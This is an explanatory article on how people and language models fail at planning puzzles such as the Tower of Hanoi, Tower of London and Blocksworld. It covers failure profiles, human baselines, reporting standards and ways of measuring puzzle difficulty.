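# Comparing how people and AI models fail at planning tasks

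## Planning tasks and failure profiles

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions before carrying it out. Psychologists measure it with small puzzles in which a person sees a starting arrangement and a target arrangement of disks, balls or blocks, and has to find the moves that lead from one to the other. AI researchers now give the same puzzles to language models, and usually compare the model's score with the average score of some group of people. Solvers with equal scores can fail on different problems, at different levels of difficulty and in different ways, which people overlook when they conclude from close scores that a model plans at human level. These differences matter for predicting how a model will do on problems outside the test.

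Psychology and AI define planning in nearly the same way. *Two Markov Solution Process Models for the Assessment of Planning* (Brancaccio, de Chiusole and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to identify and organise the actions needed for goal-directed behaviour. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal holds. According to *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, most theories of human planning assume that people use an internal model of the task to search a tree of possible moves. People have too little memory and time to search the whole tree of a complex problem, so they have to cut the search short.

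The word "before" in the definition is an idealisation. Brancaccio and colleagues distinguish pre-planning, where the solver works out the whole sequence and then acts, from interim planning, where thinking and moving alternate. Their pre-planning model better fitted people aged 14 and over, while the interim-planning model better fitted children aged 4 to 8. So anyone comparing people with a machine has to state whether each solver commits to a full plan at the outset or can look at the board after every move.

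### Three puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of n disks of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, taking only the top disk of a peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With two disks, this takes three moves. The solver moves the small disk to the middle peg, the large disk to the third peg, and then the small disk onto the large one.

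The same idea works for any number of disks. To move n disks from the first peg to the third, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the middle peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, then moves the n − 1 disks back on top of it. Moving n − 1 disks is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, because any disk may sit on the largest one. The solver applies the same steps to n − 1 disks, then to n − 2, and so on down to one. This solution is recursive, meaning that it solves a problem by solving smaller copies of it. For three disks, numbered from the smallest, and pegs A, B and C, the moves are 1 to C, 2 to B, 1 to B, 3 to C, 1 to A, 2 to C, 1 to C.

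Write M(n) for the number of moves. The recipe spends M(n − 1) moves, then one, then M(n − 1) again, so

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1.

Adding 1 to both sides gives M(n) + 1 = 2(M(n − 1) + 1). M(n) + 1 starts at 2 and doubles with each disk, so it equals 2^n, and M(n) = 2^n − 1. No shorter solution exists. The largest disk has to move at least once, and it can leave the first peg only when all the smaller disks are on one other peg. After its last move, the smaller disks are again all on one peg and still have to move to the third. Each transfer takes at least M(n − 1) moves. Three disks therefore need 7 moves, five need 31 and ten need 1,023.

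The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice devised the Tower of London, a relative of this puzzle, to measure planning impairments in patients with frontal-lobe damage. It has three balls of different colours and three rods of different heights. In *Differential Patterns of Planning Impairments in Parkinson's Disease* (Köstering, McKinlay and colleagues, 2012), participants had to move one ball at a time, could not move a ball with another on top of it, and could put at most three balls on the tall rod, two on the middle one and one on the short one. The balls can be arranged in only 36 ways, but the task is difficult because participants must reach the target arrangement in the fewest possible moves.

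Suppose the tall rod holds a blue ball with a red one on top, the middle rod holds a green ball, and the short rod is empty. The target has red alone on the tall rod, green on the middle one and blue on the short one. The shortest solution takes three moves: red goes onto green, blue goes to the short rod, and red returns to the tall rod. Starting by putting red on the short rod is legal, but it blocks blue, so the solution will take at least four moves. A puzzle's search depth is the number of moves ahead a solver must look before choosing. Here the solver must look past one preparatory move to see the first move that puts a ball where it belongs. The name "Tower of London" also covers harder versions. *Planning Following Stroke* (Andrews, Halford and colleagues, 2014) used one with four disks, where a problem can take as many as nine moves.

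Blocksworld is a task from AI research in which blocks stand on a table or on each other, and the goal is to stack some of them in a given order. In Valmeekam and colleagues' version, the solver has one hand, which holds one block at a time. The solver can pick up a block, or put another block on it, only if it is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. In one of their instances, the blue block sits on the orange block, a red and a yellow block stand beside them, and the goal is to get orange onto blue. The plan has four actions: unstack blue from orange, put blue down, pick orange up, and stack orange on blue.

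Studies differ in what they count as success and what they count as a move. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apple researchers, accepted any legal solution to the Tower of Hanoi, however long, while a Tower of London test normally fails the four-move answer above. It also counted moving a block from one place to another in Blocksworld as a single move, so the four-action instance becomes a two-move problem. Comparing results by number of moves therefore requires checking how each study counts them.

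### Models, traces and harnesses

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. It answers by producing one token at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out a long working text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. On a Hanoi problem, the trace may contain trial moves, corrections and restated positions, while the answer is just a list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues ran both the trace and the answer through a simulator because they could not tell from a final score where in the working a solution first went wrong.

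A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls external tools, keeps track of the state and repeats the cycle until the task is done. The choice of harness can decide the result on a planning puzzle. One harness might show the model the new position after each move, another refuse illegal moves, and a third let the model write and run a search program, which would immediately solve any of the small instances above.

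In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favour testing the whole system, including the harness. They concede that the ability credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison get the same tools.

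### Equal scores, different profiles

Take two made-up solvers and 100 puzzles, 20 at each search depth from one to five. Each solver gets 70 right.

| Search depth | Solver A: solved out of 20 | Solver B: solved out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 13 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 14 |
| 4 | 11 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Total | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

Solver A fails more often as depth grows. In 27 of its 30 failures, every move is legal but the plan ends in the wrong place or takes too long, which is a planning error. Solver B fails about equally often at all depths. In 24 of its 30 failures, it loses track of the position and makes an illegal move, such as taking a disk from underneath another. This is an execution error, a slip in carrying out or recording a move. With 20 puzzles per depth, chance alone shifts the score of a solver that succeeds 70% of the time by about two puzzles either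 way. Chance can therefore explain why B's score varies between 13 and 15 puzzles solved, but A's fall from 20 to 6 is far too large to be due to chance.

A solver's failure profile is how often it fails at each level of difficulty, on which problems, and with which kinds of error. A and B have the same score but very different profiles, which lead to different forecasts. A fails two more puzzles at depth two than at depth one, then three, four and five more at each successive depth. If it fails six more at depth six, it will solve none there. A gentler S-shaped curve through the same points predicts that it will solve two or three out of 20. The best guess for B at depth six is still about 14. The remedies also differ, because a harness that rejects illegal moves and asks again could raise B's score to as high as 94 out of 100 but would add at most three to A's.

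B's success rate will stay flat only if its slips come at a fixed rate per puzzle. If they come at a fixed rate per move, it will fail more often on longer solutions, and each added disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves. A solver that knows the recursive procedure perfectly but gets 1% of moves wrong will complete the 7 moves for three disks 93% of the time, the 31 moves for five disks 73% of the time, and the 127 moves for seven disks 28% of the time. With ten disks it will succeed about once in 30,000 attempts. Its success falls with the number of disks much as A's falls with depth, though nothing is wrong with its planning, so the two can be told apart only by examining their errors.

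Real data contain such splits. Köstering and colleagues reanalysed the Tower of London results of 60 older adults, half of them with Parkinson's disease. A model with one set of parameters for everybody reproduced the group's average scores but not the spread between individuals. A model with two subgroups fitted better. In one, 73% of the participants lost some accuracy at the higher search depth, and in the other, the remaining 27% dropped to floor level. The average described neither subgroup well. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), a study of how people and machines recognise distorted images, makes the general point that accuracy measures how much they fail but not how they fail.

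### Humanlike and alien failures

The comparison requires a failure profile for the model and another for a described group of people. The model's failures are humanlike if they occur on similar problems to people's failures, increase similarly with difficulty, and take similar forms. They are alien if people rarely fail on those problems, or in those ways, under comparable conditions.

GPT-4, an older model, showed a failure clearly unlike a human one on a task simpler than planning. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, report that when asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if it was 29. The likely reason is that "30" appears more often in written text. People also miscount long lists, but someone who can easily count 30 letters can also count 29.

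In most cases, people and models will fail alike in some ways and differently in others. *H-ARC* (2024) compared people with two models of that year on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. Measured by the number of edits needed to correct them, wrong answers from people and from both models were, on average, equally far from the correct ones (0.19 on a normalised scale). But the human errors differed from the models' errors by 0.25, so people and models gave substantially different wrong answers.

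These definitions depend heavily on the phrase "under comparable conditions." Solver B's illegal moves look alien compared with the errors of someone who handles real disks and can see how they are stacked, but they may look quite ordinary compared with those of someone who has to dictate 127 moves from memory.

A third possibility is that the errors are similar but have different causes. If a person and a model both go wrong around the fortieth move of a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, the person may have forgotten where the third disk was. The model may have produced a sequence that is common in its training text, even with the whole list of moves in its context. To avoid assuming that similar errors have the same cause, psychologists separate competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what a solver does on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024)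 illustrates the difference with one student who passes by cheating, without having the knowledge, and another who has the knowledge but fails from anxiety. The paper observes that researchers readily accept that a language model can succeed without the underlying ability, but almost never consider that it can fail despite having it.

### What a solver achieves and how it does so

This comparison rests on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between three levels of analysis. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses to solve the problem. The implementation level concerns how neurons, or the weights of a network, carry out those steps. Many readers misunderstand the term "computational". *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that it means what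 the system is doing, for example sorting a list of names.

The Tower of Hanoi shows why the first two levels can differ. A second procedure yields exactly the same moves as the recursive recipe. On every odd-numbered move, the solver shifts the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction round the pegs. On every even-numbered move, the solver makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. This alternating rule requires remembering only the direction and whether the next move is odd or even, whereas the recursive recipe requires keeping a list of unfinished subgoals, intermediate states such as "disks 1 to 4 on the middle peg", which grows with the number of disks.

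These two solvers make identical moves when they succeed, but we can tell them apart by their mistakes. The first will tend to lose its place when many subgoals are open at once, so it should fail more often as the number of disks grows. The second can go wrong only in choosing the direction of the first move, which depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. If it chooses wrongly, it will make 2^n − 1 legal moves for n disks and finish with the complete tower on the wrong peg. This error is as likely with three disks as with eight.

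Cognitive psychologists have long used error patterns and reaction times to infer mental processes they cannot observe, and Ku and colleagues recommend the same methods for language models. Burnell and colleagues deliberately limit their framework to what a system can accomplish, leaving open how it does so. That is enough to support a claim about the tasks in the test. A forecast for longer or deeper problems also depends on the procedure, because the two Hanoi solvers, which are indistinguishable on three disks, can behave differently on eight.

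## Saying which people the model is compared with

Whether a model plans at human level can depend on which people it is compared with, and on whether it is compared with their mean or their median score. Evaluators need to write out the whole claim before anyone takes the test, because those who pick the group or the statistic after seeing the scores can often find a version that gives the answer they wanted. A usable claim might read: "On 40 unseen four-disk Tower of London problems of five to nine moves, this model solves more at the first attempt than the median of 200 adults who have never seen the puzzle, have two minutes per problem and may not use paper."

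### What "human-level" leaves open

The most obvious omission in a comparison with "humans" is which group of people was used. A chess program that beats the typical adult may lose to most club players, and one that beats club players may still lose to the world champion.

Whether a model appears to do better than people can depend on the statistic used, even when the group stays the same. In an invented example, a group splits 73 to 27, as the Tower of London participants described earlier did. Everyone in the larger subgroup solves 80% of the deep problems and everyone in the smaller one solves 10%, so the mean is 61% and the median is 80%. A model that solves 70% scores nine points above the mean but below the median, and 73% of the people do better than it.

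Some benchmarks use a looser standard, under which people "can solve" a puzzle if at least one participant solved it. This is a reasonable way to show that people can find a solution, but it makes a poor baseline because the human score rises with the number of participants, even if they are no better at planning. If each person has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of three people solves it is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. With ten people it is 97%. There may also be no single person who could solve the whole set.

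Repeated attempts also inflate a model's score. A model with a 40% chance of success per attempt will solve about 92% of puzzles at least once in five independent attempts. If people had only one attempt per puzzle, comparing their success rate with that 92% gives the model four extra chances at each puzzle.

Practice matters especially for planning puzzles. Someone who knows the alternating rule for the Tower of Hanoi can solve it without looking ahead, so a baseline that mixes such people with beginners measures both planning and recall of the rule. A language model's training text very probably included the puzzle and its solution, so the fair comparison might be with people who have learned the solution. They are a much stronger group than the beginners psychologists usually test.

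Test conditions, including pay, time and aids, can change human scores a lot. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people 960 questions from ten benchmarks for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before the image or only after it. Their accuracy ranged from 67% in the hardest condition to 81% in the easiest, and on one benchmark the gap was 24 points. Of the 20 models tested, 13 outscored people who saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, but only six outscored people who read the question first and had unlimited time. On a subset of questions, human accuracy was also 16 to 21 points lower when participants chose from the benchmark's original list of up to five options instead of just two.

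These effects may differ in size for planning tasks, where seeing the board too briefly is rarely what limits people. But a two-minute limit on a nine-move problem, or a ban on pen and paper, is the same kind of choice, and readers cannot interpret the human score unless the evaluator states it.

### Google DeepMind's protocol

The framework from Burnell and colleagues settles many of these choices in advance. Under it, evaluators test the AI system on a broad set of cognitive tasks, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and then find where the system falls within the spread of human scores.

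Under the framework, each task should target a specific ability, so that a low score points to a particular weakness. The test items should be held out, or kept private by evaluators, so that no system can have learned the answers in training. An independent party should audit the tasks and the results. The set should include problems that people find easy and ones they find challenging, and it should vary in format, because the quirks of one format can raise or lower scores for both people and machines. The standard Tower of Hanoi fails the held-out condition, though versions with unusual starting and target positions come closer to meeting it.

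The framework proposes comparing the system with a demographically representative group of adults who have at least upper secondary education, equivalent to a high-school degree in the United States. Burnell and colleagues want a broad sample, but they set these limits because they also want to know how systems will perform in real situations, which require knowledge and abilities that people develop fully only in adulthood and usually sharpen through schooling. Participants get the same tools, instructions, worked examples and response format as the system.

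This is a sensible default for claims about people in general, but not for claims about professional schedulers or strong chess players, who would make up a tiny part of such a sample. It also rules out reusing human scores from many clinical studies. Half of the Tower of London participants above had Parkinson's disease, so beating their average would not show that a model matches typical adults.

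The results form a profile over ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing outputs such as text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. For each faculty, evaluators calculate the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms. A system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each faculty. At the 99th percentile on all ten, it matches almost anyone in the sample, though the framework calls for further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from this result. A stricter test would require the system to match the best participant on every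 faculty, but the uncertainty in the best score is hard to quantify.

Comparing a model with the best human performers requires a large sample. A random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of including nobody from the top 1% of the population. Evaluators need about 300 people for a 95% chance of including at least one, so a study of 50 people provides almost no support for a claim about the 99th percentile.

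The framework lists planning as an executive function, one of the abilities that regulate thought and action in pursuit of a goal. Its appendix defines planning as "the ability to formulate sequences of future actions to achieve specific goals", and adds that the process can be broadly understood as building and pruning some kind of decision tree. The other executive functions it lists are goal setting and maintenance, inhibitory control, cognitive flexibility, conflict resolution and working memory. Problem solving, a separate faculty, also relies heavily on planning.

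This arrangement makes it hard to assess planning alone, because the simplest way to score a faculty, according to Burnell and colleagues, is to combine the results of all its tasks. A system could score well above the median on executive functions because it switches between tasks easily and holds a lot of information, yet plan worse than most people. Anyone who makes a claim about planning should therefore report the planning tasks separately. Even then, solvers A and B from the earlier example would receive the same percentile.

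The 2026 paper profiles only three hypothetical systems, so it offers a method but no findings about how well any real model plans. It also recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty from three sources: poor or narrow tasks, tasks that fail to isolate the ability being tested, and randomness in the systems, which can give very different results when they repeat the same task.

### Fifty people with one problem each

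In an older study, Valmeekam and colleagues tested language models on Blocksworld and also asked 50 people to solve it, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person read the same description of the rules as the models, saw a worked example and practised on it. They then received one instance, picked at random from a set of 500.

Participants first wrote a plan in their own words, then translated it step by step, choosing actions from a list. A program checked the translated plan. The researchers also read the written plans to check for translation mistakes, which helps separate interface errors from planning failures. Participants earned $8.12 an hour plus a 50-cent bonus, which rose to a dollar for a valid plan and fell to nothing for an invalid one. The instructions recommended using pen and paper.

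Of the 50 participants, 39 produced a valid plan, or 78%. The best of the three models, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, solved 41 of 600 instances, or 6.8%. Those models are long out of date, but the human figure can still be compared with a newer model's score, although it is less exact than it looks.

A standard way to express the uncertainty in a success rate is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate p among n people, its ends are

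(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.78 and n = 50, this comes to (0.818 ± 0.121)/1.077, or from about 65% to 87%. The interval allows only for the luck of drawing these 50 people and instances. It says nothing about whether Prolific users with pen and paper resemble adults in general.

The interval is narrow enough to show that people do better than a model at 7%, so Valmeekam and colleagues were right to conclude that most people could do what the models could not. But it is too wide to show whether people do better or worse than a model at 75% or 85%. Narrowing the margin to about five points either way would take roughly 260 people. The same researchers tested a second group of 23 people, who worked without assistance, in a study of whether a model's suggestions help human planners. Seventeen of them (74%) succeeded, with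 an interval from 54% to 87%, which is consistent with the first result but also with quite a few others.

Of the 39 people who gave a valid plan, 35 gave one that was as short as possible. That is 90% of the valid plans and 70% of all participants. The paper compares the 70% with the models' scores on a separate task, which asked them to minimise the time taken. The people were not asked for a shortest plan. Some of the four who gave a longer one might have improved it on request, so 70% probably understates what this group could do under the models' instructions.

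A more basic limit for comparing failures is that 50 participants with one instance each can cover at most 50 of the 500 instances, so at least 450 have no human result. Most of the others have a result from only one person. When that person failed, the instance may have been hard, or the person may have been a weak planner or distracted that day, and we can't tell which from these data. The 11 failures show that some people fail at Blocksworld, but not which problems are hard for people, which is half of a failure profile.

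A crossed design, in which many people attempt the same problems, avoids this. If all 50 participants had attempted the same ten instances, each instance would have had 50 results, enough to distinguish an instance that 90% of people solve from one that 50% solve. The ten results from each person would also separate strong planners from weak ones. But these 500 results would give less information than one result from each of 500 people, because results from the same person tend to be similar. An evaluator who puts n = 500 into the formula above will therefore get an interval that is much too narrow. Ten instances may also represent the other 490 badly, which is a reason to choose ones that span the range of difficulty.

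Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, use "human-level" for matching people's accuracy and "human-like" for showing similar errors, uncertainty and spread of responses. They advise researchers to say which population they want to model, and whether they mean one individual's pattern of errors or the pattern across many people. An evaluator can support a human-level claim with a good average from a well-chosen sample, but needs the crossed design to support a human-like claim.

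Ying and colleagues also warn against treating a benchmark's answer key as a human standard. They gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks, mostly about social matters, morality and humor, and the participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average. Planning puzzles largely avoid this problem because a simulator can check whether a plan works. But evaluators may then skip testing people and assume they would score close to 100%, even though more than a fifth of the people tested on Blocksworld failed.

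### How often baselines are missing

Many benchmarks have no human baseline, and many existing baselines are described too briefly to interpret. Kang and colleagues reviewed the papers that introduced 101 vision-language benchmarks. Only 49 included any human evaluation, and 28 of those gave a human score but not the number of participants, which leaves at most 21 that gave both. One paper stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues note that these are gaps in documentation, and that some of the human studies may have been careful. On the V* benchmark, the published human score was 99%, but participants in Kang and colleagues' own study reached at most 61% on a sample of its questions, in a two-option format that should have been easier. The fixed display size in their study may have made small details in large images impossible to make out. Readers cannot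 tell how the participants behind the published score viewed the images.

Reporting standards have begun to cover human baselines. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assesses benchmarks against 46 criteria, including whether they include a human performance level. To get full marks on this criterion, developers must report the score and explain how they obtained it, including whether the people were average or expert. But all criteria carry equal weight, so a benchmark can get a respectable total without testing any people.

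In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for the reports that AI companies publish about dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and they expect it to extend to other fields fairly easily. Under the standard, a report that uses a human baseline should describe the sample and how the evaluators recruited it, give the human statistics and any differences from the AI test, and explain how the evaluators elicited the human performance, for instance through instructions and incentives. A report without a baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of comparison. STREAM grades the quality of reporting, not the quality of the baseline, so a baseline of five colleagues could score well if the report described it thoroughly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025)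 compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences. Example test items and details of test conditions were among the weaker areas across the industry.

A claim such as "AI plans worse than people" needs to specify the model as carefully as the people. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined published evaluations of language models and estimated that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general from evidence about particular models. Only 18.4% of the full papers gave the date of the evaluation. Among full papers on reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

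### Running the human test

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, offer three principles for a fair comparison. Researchers should design the test with the differences between people and algorithms in mind, give both sides matched trials, and follow the normal practices of experimental psychology, many of which machine learning papers have skipped. For example, members of the research team should not be participants, because they have fixed ideas about how to do the task. A small pilot should check that people understand the instructions and that the pay is fair. Participants should get the problems in random or counterbalanced order, and the results should include a measure of how much people vary. Cowley and colleagues note that one influential claim that an image classifier had surpassed human performance relied on a single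 human annotator.

Their own demonstration, in which people and an algorithm learned to recognise new objects, shows why a claim should also state the mix of problems. They used artificial shapes so that participants could not draw on past experience, and collected 50 responses per trial. On hard trials with object classes that both had seen five times, the algorithm scored 80% and people 72%. With a class seen only once, people scored 70% and the algorithm 37%. A test would therefore have favoured the algorithm if it used mainly familiar classes, and people if it used mainly new ones. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, add that researchers' human point of view can affect how they interpret such results.

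When comparing failures, it is better to keep the problems that people fail, because researchers can't find out whether the model fails the same ones if they remove them. Cowley and colleagues suggest that researchers may drop trials that are too difficult or frustrating, since discouraged participants stop trying. That is a real risk, but researchers can address it by spreading the hard problems among easier ones and paying participants for effort. Evaluators should also decide in advance whether giving up counts as a failure and which signs of inattention will exclude a participant. Excluding everyone who scores badly would raise the human baseline and remove the lower part of the human range.

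The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, has been revised. Such a revision can change how a model compares with people even if the model's answers stay the same. Revising a baseline is legitimate as long as readers can see the revision.

### What a baseline report must state

- How many people took part, how the evaluators recruited them, and their age, education and experience with the task or its known solutions.
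- Whom the evaluators excluded, and under which rule.
- Which problems they used, how many each person attempted and how many people attempted each problem.
- The instructions, practice, number of attempts, time limit, aids and pay, with every difference from the model's conditions.
- What counted as success, including whether participants had to find a shortest plan and how the evaluators scored those who gave up.
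- The statistic behind the claim, its uncertainty and the spread between individuals.
- The exact model, its settings and harness, and the date of the test.
- If nobody took the test, the reason, and what stands in for the human score.

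## Setting difficulty by search depth and subgoals

A failure profile requires problems ranked by difficulty, and most studies rank them by the minimum number of moves needed to solve them, which a program can compute for any small puzzle. But people can solve nearly all of one set of five-move puzzles and fail more than half of another, because they go wrong at particular decisions, and even a long solution may contain few of these. An evaluator who sorts problems only by length can therefore miss whether a model fails in the same places as people.

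### Two puzzles of three moves

Two Tower of London puzzles can start from the position used earlier, with red on top of blue on the tall rod, green on the middle rod and the short rod empty. In the direct puzzle, the target has green on the short rod and blue on top of red on the middle rod. The solver moves green to the short rod, red to the middle rod and blue onto red, and each move puts a ball in its final place.

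In the blocked puzzle, the target has red alone on the tall rod and blue on top of green on the middle rod. Green is already in place, but blue can't move because red is on top of it, and blue is in red's place. The shortest solution is to move red to the short rod, move blue onto green, and move red back to the tall rod. Moving red onto green also frees blue, but the solution then takes four moves instead of three.

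Both puzzles start from the same position and end with two balls stacked and one alone. Each has exactly one shortest solution, which takes three moves. Someone who picked legal moves at random would find it once in 48 attempts in the direct puzzle and once in 32 in the blocked one, so the blocked puzzle is slightly easier to solve by chance.

Blocked problems are harder than direct ones for people who are just learning to plan. In *Planning Steps Forward in Development*, Unterrainer, Ruh and colleagues (2013) gave 45 preschool children three-move problems of both types, keeping the general shape of the target the same. Four-year-olds solved 75% of the direct problems but fewer than half of the blocked ones. Each child saw only two problems of each type. Healthy adults rarely fail any three-move problem, so testing the same contrast in adults requires harder problems.

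### What makes a puzzle hard for people

Psychologists measure search depth by counting the preparatory moves before the first piece reaches its final place. This depth is zero for the direct puzzle and one for the blocked puzzle.

People may also find it hard to tell in which order the balls should reach their places. The order is clear when the target has all three balls on one rod, because they must be placed from bottom to top, but it is ambiguous when each ball is on its own rod.

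The number of shortest solutions also affects difficulty, since a solver who hesitates between two equally short routes can pick either. Other routes are traps because they get the first ball to its goal position as quickly as the best route does but take more moves in total.

In a goal-subgoal conflict, the correct move takes a piece away from where it has to end up. One of the six-move problems used by Andrews and colleagues starts with a yellow disk on top of a white one on the left peg, and a blue disk on top of a black one on the right peg. Yellow and blue must end on the pegs where they started, and white and black must end on the middle peg. The solver has to take yellow off its peg, move white and bring yellow back, then do the same with blue and black. Removing yellow looks like a mistake if you judge progress by the number of disks on the correct pegs. People without brain injury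 earned 98% of the available points on the three problems that Andrews and colleagues rated simplest, but 47% on the six they rated most complex, including this one.

In *Planning in Parkinson's disease*, McKinlay, Kaller and colleagues (2008) separated several of these features. They tested 30 people with Parkinson's disease and 30 matched controls, all aged 50 to 80, and told them the minimum number of moves for each problem. When the problems had an unambiguous order and no traps, controls solved 100% of those with three moves, 92% of those with four and 94% of those with five. The five-move problems also required one more preparatory move than the four-move problems, but controls were no less accurate on them.

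The same people then attempted five-move problems that did contain traps. Both groups were less accurate on problems with two preparatory moves than on problems with one. An ambiguous order clearly reduced accuracy in people with Parkinson's disease but had no significant effect on the controls, so a feature that predicts failure in one group may not predict it in another.

Two of McKinlay and colleagues' problem types make a good pair for showing what a move count misses. Both take five moves, both start with two preparatory moves, both have a single shortest solution, and both end with all the balls on one rod. Without a trap, participants solved about 93%. With one, they solved about 43%, by an estimate from the two-subgroup model that Köstering and colleagues fitted to the same results. The model multiplies a baseline success rate by a factor for each added demand. In the larger subgroup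 (73% of people), the baseline was 0.76 and the factor for greater depth was 0.78. In the smaller one, the factor for greater depth was zero. The expected success rate is therefore

0.73 × 0.76 × 0.78 + 0.27 × 0 = 0.43.

McKinlay and colleagues suspect that most people started moving once they had found a way to get the first ball into its goal position, without planning the whole solution. At that point, the trap looks as good as the best route. The effect of traps was the same size in people with and without Parkinson's disease, so the disease does not explain it.

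Some preparatory moves add more difficulty than others. In *Planning and Problem solving Using the Five disc Tower of London Task*, Ward and Allport (1997) had healthy adults plan a complete solution and then carry it out as fast as possible. Errors and preparation time rose steadily with the number of subgoal chunks, which are unbroken runs of preparatory moves between the same pegs. Moving three disks out of the way to one peg is a single chunk, presumably because it takes one decision. Preparation also took longer when people had more competing options at critical steps.

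Move counts can still predict failure well in a particular test. In Andrews and colleagues' set of 15 problems, accuracy correlated at −0.90 with the number of moves and −0.89 with search depth. But problems with more moves also tended to require deeper search (r = 0.83). Together with a measure of relational complexity, these two measures explained 88% of the variation in accuracy between problems, and 73 of those 88 percentage points could not be attributed to any single measure. The order of presentation may also have strengthened both correlations, because harder problems came later and testing stopped after two consecutive failures.

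The Freiburg version of the Tower of London balances search depth and goal order across its problems. *A novel index to measure pre-planning in the Tower of London task* reports that difficulty in this set rises steadily with the number of moves. So the number of moves is a usable measure of difficulty if the test's designers have controlled the other features. It is unreliable for comparing two benchmarks, or a benchmark with a clinical test, because problems of the same length may have quite different structures.

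### Counting subgoals in the Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver using the recursive method must form new subgoals at some moves but not others. The table gives the number of new subgoals for three disks that start on peg A and must end on peg C.

| Move | Action | New goals formed just before it | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disk 1 to C | Three-disk tower to C; two-disk tower to B | 2 |
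| 2 | Disk 2 to B | None | 0 |
| 3 | Disk 1 to B | None | 0 |
| 4 | Disk 3 to C | None | 0 |
| 5 | Disk 1 to A | Two-disk tower to C | 1 |
| 6 | Disk 2 to C | None | 0 |
| 7 | Disk 1 to C | None | 0 |

This count includes the overall goal but leaves out single-disk transfers, which need no further planning. Counting those transfers and leaving out the overall goal would give 2, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 1. Either convention is reasonable, but an evaluator has to choose one before looking at the errors. With four disks, the table's convention gives three new goals before move 1, one before move 5, two before move 9, one before move 13 and none before the other eleven moves.

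Carpenter, Just and Shell found in *What One Intelligence Test Measures* that people's errors in the Tower of Hanoi cluster at the moves where they have to form new subgoals. In 2001, John Anderson and Scott Douglass analysed 15-move problems and found that forming, storing and retrieving goals all affected how long people took over a move, with retrieval having the largest effect. In the three-disk puzzle, the solver has to retrieve a goal at move 4 that was formed before move 1. How much people can hold in memory while they do this is a separate source of difficulty.

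The position of the first error can therefore help identify the solver's method. Four of the 15 moves in the four-disk puzzle require new subgoals. If a solver slips at random, about 27% of its first errors will fall on those four moves. A much higher share would suggest that it is forming subgoals, as the recursive method requires. The alternating rule described earlier needs no subgoals after the first move, so a solver using it should not show error peaks at moves 5, 9 and 13.

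### How people keep planning affordable

With two options at each step, an eight-move plan has 2^8, or 256, possible sequences. People use shortcuts to avoid examining every sequence, and these shortcuts help predict the errors people make.

One shortcut is to stop exploring a route when it looks bad. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, had people plan routes of up to eight moves through six positions, where each move won or lost a fixed number of points. Participants stopped evaluating a route as soon as it included a large loss, even when this lowered their total score. If a route loses 70 points and then wins 140, someone who stops at the loss will miss a net gain of 70. The habit also saves a lot of work, since abandoning one of the two opening moves halves the tree to 128 sequences. A goal-subgoal conflict might mislead people in the same way, because the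 right route begins with an apparent loss. However, puzzles have no points, and the comparison remains untested here.

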